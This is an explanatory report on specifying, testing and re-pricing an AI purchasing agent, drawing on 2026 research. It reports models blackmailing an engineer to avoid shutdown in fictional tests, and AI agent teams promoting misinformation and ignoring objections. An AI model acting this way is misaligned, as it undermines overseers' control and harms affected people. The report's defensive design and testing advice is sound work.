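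The best evidence on this kind of carry-over comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a very similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

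Even then, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. A dataset about a tenth of the size, in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma rather than facing one itself, produced the same improvement on the original test and the best overall result in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

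A company might therefore get more from examples that explain why B's punctuality and lower emissions justify its extra cost than from examples that only name B as the winner. This is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues studied plainly wrong acts rather than rates of exchange. An honest model can still value a tonne of emissions at 140 euros. The preferred answers in Foster and Rawski's training data also gave reasons, and most of the learned weights still missed their targets, although their model was much smaller.

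In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. This smaller finding matters to any company that gives its agent a different name, so the manufacturer should test its agent under the name and role it will have at work.

Whoever does fine-tune should keep some kinds of decision out of the training data and use them as a test. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reserves for testing some ways of presenting a choice, such as a sure payment against a larger one that depends on an uncertain event. The manufacturer could train on component tenders and test on transport contracts. It would have to fine-tune and test again whenever the board changed a price or the vendor withdrew the model.

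### Leaving the sum to code

The second route avoids most of these problems because the model never chooses. It reads each bid and reports the cost, the expected percentage of late deliveries and the tonnes of emissions. Code then calculates an adjusted cost:

adjusted cost = cost + 24,000 × late deliveries (%) + 80 × emissions (tonnes)

B wins because it has the lowest figure, 1.400 million euros, compared with 1.440 million for C and 1.464 million for A. This is the same additive model written in euros, so the gaps between options match those in the first section. The formula needs no weights and does not change when a range changes.

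If the board raises the price of emissions to 100 euros, someone changes one number and the agent applies the new price exactly. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) also argues for adjustable weights, but for the smaller decision of which step an AI agent should take next. Its formula subtracts weighted penalties for cost, uncertainty and repetition from the expected gain. An operator who needs faster answers can raise the weight on cost, whereas a trained policy would need retraining when prices or service targets changed.

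The model must give the code facts about each bid, not estimates of what the bid is worth to the company. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function fits a model's answers about worth well. If the answers value one item at 50 euros and another at 30, they should also put the fair payment for swapping them at 20, but they often fail checks of this kind. Boresta and colleagues describe LISTEN, a system that uses a language model to turn a written description of someone's priorities into the coefficients of a linear formula. That could produce a first draft for a company with no agreed prices. The manufacturer's board has already approved prices, and a model shouldn't reinterpret them.

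Bad estimates can still change the award. B leads C by 40,000 euros, which is equivalent to 1.67 percentage points of late deliveries. If the model estimates that 6% of B's deliveries are late instead of the correct 4%, C wins by 8,000 euros, even though the code applies the prices correctly.

The model should also give a few possible outcomes with their probabilities and leave the averaging to the code. Suppose there is a 70% chance that B will deliver 4% of its loads late and a 30% chance that it will deliver 10% late. The most likely figure is 4%, but the formula is linear, so the code should use the average, which is 5.8%. With that figure, C comes out 3,200 euros ahead.

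A model's built-in priorities could also affect its estimates, for instance by making them more pessimistic for suppliers with high emissions. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by having the model estimate each figure separately, with the prices and other bids withheld and the supplier's name removed where possible. Prompts are a poor way to keep facts and values apart. In Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis study, giving models a probability of illness changed both their beliefs and the weight they seemed to give to avoiding a deferral.

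None of this enforces anything if the model can place an order itself. The purchasing system should accept awards only from the code, and the model should have no password that lets it bypass the code.

Some of the work will still depend on a prompt, because no formula can score every sentence a model might write when negotiating with suppliers. The manufacturer can use the prompt to tell the model which improvements to request, keep their prices in the code, and have the code score every revised offer. The model might negotiate better if the prompt also stated that a point of punctuality is worth 24,000 euros, but a supplier who got that figure out of it could charge 23,000 for the improvement and keep nearly all the benefit.

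### A specification for the purchasing agent

The specification below uses the second route. The prices, and who may change them, follow the division of authority the manufacturer has already agreed on.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Task | Recommend one bid for a year's supply of the component. The purchasing manager signs the contract. |
| Hard limits | The supplier is not under sanctions, can supply the full volume, holds a valid safety certificate and has no unresolved serious violations. Code checks each condition against a named register or document. |
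| Model's job | For each bid, report annual cost, late deliveries and emissions, with possible outcomes, their probabilities and the passage or record that supports them. Do not recommend a supplier. |
| Price of lateness | 24,000 euros a point. The chief executive may set it between 18,000 and 30,000. |
| Price of emissions | 80 euros a tonne. Only the board may change it. |
| Rule | Among the bids that meet every hard limit, recommend the one with the lowest adjusted cost. |
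| Approved ranges | 1.0 to 1.4 million euros, 2 to 12% late, 500 to 2,500 tonnes |
| Cases for a person | No bid meets the limits; a bid falls outside the ranges; a figure has no source; the model refuses to process a bid; the leading bids tie or differ noticeably in injury risk; stocks are low enough to change the cost of a late delivery; or a plausible error in an estimate would change the winner. |
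| Changes | No price changes between the opening of the bids and the award. The model cannot read or edit the prices. |
| Record | Bids, estimates, sources, prices, model version, adjusted costs and any decision by a person to overrule the result |
| Expiry | Twelve months after the board's approval |

The twelve months are only a suggestion, and the board might prefer a shorter period for a new agent. The rule about plausible errors will probably send the most cases to a person at first. To apply it, the code repeats the calculation with the low and high ends of each estimate. If the model's estimate is that B will deliver 3 to 6% of its loads late, C wins at the upper end, so the tender goes to the purchasing manager. The manager has to find out whether B will deliver more than about 5.7% of its loads late, but does not have to reconsider what punctuality or emissions are worth. A call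 to two of B's current customers might be enough.

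## Testing the agent and revising the weights

The manufacturer's code prices every tonne of emissions at 80 euros, but the agent can still award contracts as if the price were different. Suppose the language model that reads the bids overestimates late deliveries by one percentage point for every 1,000 tonnes a supplier emits. At 24,000 euros a point, this error penalizes the supplier's bid by another 24 euros a tonne, so the agent chooses suppliers as if the price were 104 euros. The settings would still show 80 euros, so only a test of the agent's choices would reveal the error.

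Agents that rely on a prompt or on fine-tuning need the same test. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model to have particular attitudes to risk and came very close to their targets, but most of the weights in Foster and Rawski's experiment were off target. A company that fine-tunes a model cannot know whether it has hit its target until it tests the model.

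### Estimating the agent's prices

The analyst writes pairs of bids the agent has never seen, using the kind of documents real suppliers send. Each pair tests one trade-off. To test the price the agent puts on emissions, the analyst makes both bids equally late but has one cost more and emit less. If the cleaner bid costs 80,000 euros more and emits 1,000 tonnes less, the pair breaks even at 80 euros a tonne. By changing the extra cost, the analyst can find the price at which the agent switches from the cleaner bid to the cheaper one.

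Suppose the analyst writes 20 pairs for each of five break-even prices and shows every pair in both orders, with these results:

| Break-even price, € per tonne | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner bid chosen, out of 40 | 39 | 35 | 23 | 9 | 2 |

Fitting the logit model used for the choice surveys to these counts gives the price at which the agent would be equally likely to choose either bid. The best estimate is about 104 euros, with a 95% interval of roughly 99 to 109 if all 200 answers are independent. They probably aren't, because each pair appears twice. The analyst can allow for this by resampling whole pairs and refitting the model each time, which will usually widen the interval. Writing more pairs is better than repeating the same ones, because the analyst learns little about other pairs from a hundred answers about one.

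Before the test, whoever approved the price should set an acceptable range, say 70 to 90 euros. The agent passes only if the whole interval lies inside that range. A very short test might give an interval of 20 to 200, so an interval that includes 80 is not enough to pass. The analyst then does the same for lateness and repeats both tests for small and large contracts, since the models in Collins and colleagues' experiments changed their exchange rates with the stakes.

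### What hotel bookings reveal about testing

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, ran a similar test on 28 language models booking hotels in New York. The models faced 3,600 choices between two or three hotels, each in two orders, with prices and review scores that varied from one appearance to the next. Five models chose whichever hotel came first at least 88% of the time. Kireyev left them out of the price estimates because a model that ignores the options has no trade-off to measure. An organization should check whether its agent chooses by position before measuring the agent's trade-offs.

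For the other models, Kireyev separated how consistently a model chose from what it preferred. A consistent model gets large coefficients on everything, so its price coefficient is not directly comparable with another model's. Dividing the coefficient on review scores by the coefficient on price removes this effect and gives the value of a review point in dollars. For a room at about $250 a night, one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth from $68 to $1,071, depending on the model. More consistent models did not lean systematically towards either price or quality.

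The figure was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A company that switched to a smaller model in the same family to save on fees could therefore pay more for its hotels, and the same is probably true of components.

The dollar amounts also depended on how the test presented the options, although the order of the models stayed the same. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) likewise found that changing the prompt could strongly shift the preferences revealed in a travel agent's choices. The manufacturer should therefore test its agent with the same prompt, documents and settings that the agent will have at work.

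Occasional lapses, which are answers unrelated to the options, need separate treatment. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates them together with a model's preferences and precision. If an agent answers at random 4% of the time, it will pick the wrong one of two bids in 2% of cases, even when the other is far better. Fitting an ordinary logit model to those choices may wrongly suggest that the agent barely distinguishes between bids. If no single price fits the agent's choices, the analyst should report that, because an average price would hide it. Ford and colleagues found a similar problem in models' judgements of worth.

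### Cases with a right answer

Some cases have a right answer whatever the board thinks a tonne is worth:

| Test | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on every objective | A copy of B that costs more, arrives late more often and emits more | Never recommended |
| New order | The same bids, listed differently | Same recommendation |
| Irrelevant extra bid | A third bid that is worse than both others on everything | Same recommendation |
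| Hard limit broken | By far the best bid, but the safety certificate expired last month | Excluded, with the reason |
| Hard limit barely met | The certificate is valid on the required date, with a week to spare | Kept in |

Buchanan and Foster ran tests like the first three on models choosing between investments with different returns and risks. The models nearly always rejected an investment that was worse on both, and they ranked the others consistently. But changing an option's position, or adding an inferior third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), so they might do better with time to reason. The analyst should still use close pairs for these two tests, because easy pairs would hide these effects.

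An agent that breaks a hard limit at a rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of passing all n independent tests. If it breaks limits 9% of the time, it still has about a 6% chance of passing all 30 tests in a set of that size. After 300 tests without a breach, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% in cases of that kind. Since code applies the limits, most failures will probably come from the model misreading a document, so the tests should include some certificates that are poor scans or that name a different factory from the one that will make the component.

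### When to act and when to ask

An agent that passes these tests must still handle uncertainty about the approved prices. If the weights on lateness and emissions stay in the ratio 3:2, B is the best bid for any weight on cost from 0.40 to about 0.61. As the weight on cost rises across that range, the price of lateness falls from 36,000 to about 15,700 euros a point, and the price of emissions falls from 120 to about 52 euros a tonne. If the board is sure only that the weight on cost should be between 0.45 and 0.55, the agent can recommend B without asking, because B is the best bid throughout that range.

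The two prices may also be uncertain separately. Suppose the board considers anything from 18,000 to 30,000 euros a point and from 50 to 100 euros a tonne defensible. With L as the price of lateness and E as the price of emissions, B beats both rivals if

5L + 800E > 120,000 (against A) and L + 700E < 120,000 (against C)

The agent needs to check only the lowest and highest prices. The first sum is 130,000 euros at the lowest prices, and the second is 100,000 euros at the highest, so B wins at every price in the range.

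It should check errors in the bid figures together with the range of prices, because separate checks can miss a change in the winner. Suppose the model estimates that 3 to 5% of B's deliveries will be late. B wins across that range at the approved prices, and across the range of prices if 4% are late. But if 5% are late and both prices are at their highest, C wins by 10,000 euros.

Under the specification, the agent refers such a tender to a person. That is sensible for a new agent, but it may lead to many questions about small sums. Later, the board could let the agent proceed whenever the most the company could lose by choosing the recommended bid is below a set amount. In this case, the agent would recommend B if the threshold were 15,000 euros a year but would ask a person if it were 5,000.

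The question should be the narrowest one that could settle the award. Here, a firm figure of 4% for B's late deliveries would remove the doubt. If the answer depends on what a tonne is worth, the question must go to the board.

### Correct weights on an incomplete list

None of these tests would reveal harm to something the manufacturer left off its list. Suppose a supplier can lower its price by 1,000 euros for every tonne of waste it discharges into a river, and t tonnes do 20t² euros of harm to the people who live nearby. The first 25 tonnes save 25,000 euros and do 12,500 euros of harm. At 50 tonnes the harm equals the saving, and at 100 tonnes it is twice the saving. The agent counts only the saving, so it rates the bid higher with every tonne, even if its prices for lateness and emissions are accurate.

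Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot keeps raising its score on that objective until it gets as close as possible to the highest feasible score.

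The result also requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of states s with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u, where U is the person's utility and C(s) ≤ 0 means that s is feasible. Under these assumptions, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, no matter how carefully the listed attributes are chosen.

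An agent that picks one of three bids a year is very different from this robot, and pollution laws may stop a river from getting bad enough for the theorem to apply. The more realistic danger comes from the suppliers. If they learn over many tenders that the agent rewards low prices and ignores waste, those that discharge more will win more often, and the others will be under pressure to copy them.

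Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of attributes. The second is to change the objective regularly, which works if the robot wastes nothing, the objective always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the person revises it before the robot has changed much. An agent that places hundreds of orders a month therefore needs more frequent reviews than one that awards a single annual contract.

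Contracts between people pose a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The expiry date in the manufacturer's specification can prompt a similar renegotiation, as long as the board then reviews the list of objectives as well as the prices.

### Treating stated weights as evidence

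An agent could also recognize for itself when its weights may not apply. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the objective a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, to be read in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their model is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ])

w̃ is the set of weights the designer stated, and w* is the set they really want. φ describes the results an agent gets by following w̃ in the situations the designer considered, E is the average over those results, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*.

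Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the board cares about discharges into rivers. If no bidder in the tenders the board reviewed discharged anything, the awards would be the same whether or not the board cared, so its silence about rivers isn't evidence and the odds stay even. Now suppose several bidders did discharge waste. A board that cared would have lost 60,000 euros in value by leaving the river out, and a board that didn't care would have lost as much by including it. If β is 1/20,000 per euro, the board's silence makes it about 95% likely that it doesn't care.

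Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a target and stay off the grass. Its designer had seen only maps without lava. On new maps, a robot that followed its objective literally would drive through lava if that route was shorter. The robot that reasoned about what its designer meant chose the route with the best worst case across the plausible objectives, and mostly avoided the lava.

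This robot performed much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known types of ground, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The manufacturer's specification has the same weakness. The model reduces every bid to cost, lateness and emissions, so the code receives no information about a discharge into a river. The model should also list any effect on people or the environment that those three figures leave out, and the code should pass such bids to a person.

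Asking is better than rejecting the bid automatically because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They too used simulated designers, and their method can only find objectives already included in the robot's set of possibilities.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach by having people write a separate objective for each of several environments and then combining the objectives. This made the task easier and gave better results. The manufacturer could ask the board to set prices separately for components, packaging and transport. If the board priced a tonne of emissions at 80 euros for components and packaging but 200 for transport, the list might be missing something about transport, such as noise or local air pollution.

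### Testing teams of agents

If a manufacturer divides the work among agents, with one reading bids, another negotiating and a third checking certificates, testing each agent separately may not be enough. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical rules. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. The other two were software projects.

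With Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, the teams did better on the business goals than single agents but followed their behaviour specification less closely. Language models graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 against a rubric based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals got top marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded.

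Shen and colleagues suggest two causes after reading the transcripts. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical concerns that an agent responsible for the whole proposal would consider. When an agent did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one software run, one agent promised in the team's documentation to limit misinformation in a list of recommended news, but another agent wrote ranking code that moved articles with high misinformation scores up the list. 88% of the team's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent.

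The ethics score measures agreement with one company's rules, not ethics in general, and it does not directly measure stakeholder weights. As a check, people rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They also scored the teams lower, but only one crowdworker rated each proposal. The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and in a hospital software task but remained in the news task. The OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored poorly with or without a team.

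These results are a good reason to test the whole team on the same cases used to test a single agent. They also support keeping the prices and hard limits in the code that makes the final recommendation, where no agent can drop them when handing a task to another. If an agent raises an objection, the system should send it straight to the purchasing manager.

### Priorities that change midway

Some agents manage long projects, during which the organization's priorities may change. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which a manager agent assigns work to AI agents and simulated people. They ran GPT-5 on 20 projects, including a product recall and a contract negotiation. One version of the manager reasoned before every step, another assigned all the tasks at the start, and a third could take only randomly chosen kinds of action.

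| Manager | Goals achieved (0–1) | Constraints followed (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Reasoned at each step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assigned everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Assigning everything at the start achieved more and was faster in 16 of the 20 projects, but reasoning at each step followed the constraints better. No version did well on goals, constraints and time together. Newer models would probably do better, though this trade-off between speed and care may remain.

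The simulator can also change the stakeholder's weights during a project, typically shifting the emphasis from speed to quality and then to compliance. Masters and colleagues report how well the results matched the stakeholder's preferences overall, but they do not score adaptation to these changes separately, so the benchmark does not show whether an agent follows the new priorities or keeps to the old ones.

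The manufacturer can test this itself by having the analyst simulate a series of tenders and raise the price of emissions from 80 to 150 euros halfway through. The code will apply the new price at once, and C will rank above B. The model that negotiates with suppliers may still request the improvements that mattered under the old price, especially if its earlier messages remain in its context.

### When to ask people again

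Some changes call for a new test of the agent and others for new interviews with the people who set the prices.

| Event | What to do first | When to ask people again |
|---|---|---|
| Bids outside the approved ranges | Recompute any stored weights from the approved prices | If nobody has considered what such levels would mean |
| New model, prompt or document format | Repeat the full test before the agent makes another recommendation | Only if the test reveals a trade-off nobody has priced |
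| A newly affected group | Ask what matters to it and revise the list of objectives | Always |
| Repeated overrides | Sort them by reason | If they point to a different price |

Prices need to be re-elicited after a change of range because they may not hold at the new levels. If a bidder offers 25% late deliveries, the factory might run out of stock, and each point could then cost far more than 24,000 euros. A vendor's update gives the board no reason to value a tonne differently, but it can change what the agent buys, as the differences within the GPT-5.4 family suggest. The manufacturer should therefore ask its vendor for notice of updates and keep the old version running until the new one passes.

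Overrides are the most informative trigger because they happen during real work. Suppose the purchasing manager normally overrules 5% of recommendations because of factual errors. At that rate, six or more overrides in 40 tenders would happen only about 1.4% of the time. But the reasons for the overrides matter more than the count. If the manager keeps correcting delivery records, the model's estimates should be checked. If the manager repeatedly pays 60,000 euros more to avoid 500 tonnes of emissions, those choices imply a price of at least 120 euros a tonne, and the board should hear the manager's reasons.

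The board may decide the manager is wrong and keep the price at 80 euros. Having no overrides can also be a bad sign, because a busy manager may be approving every recommendation without reading it. In one tender out of ten, the manager could choose a bid before seeing the agent's answer.
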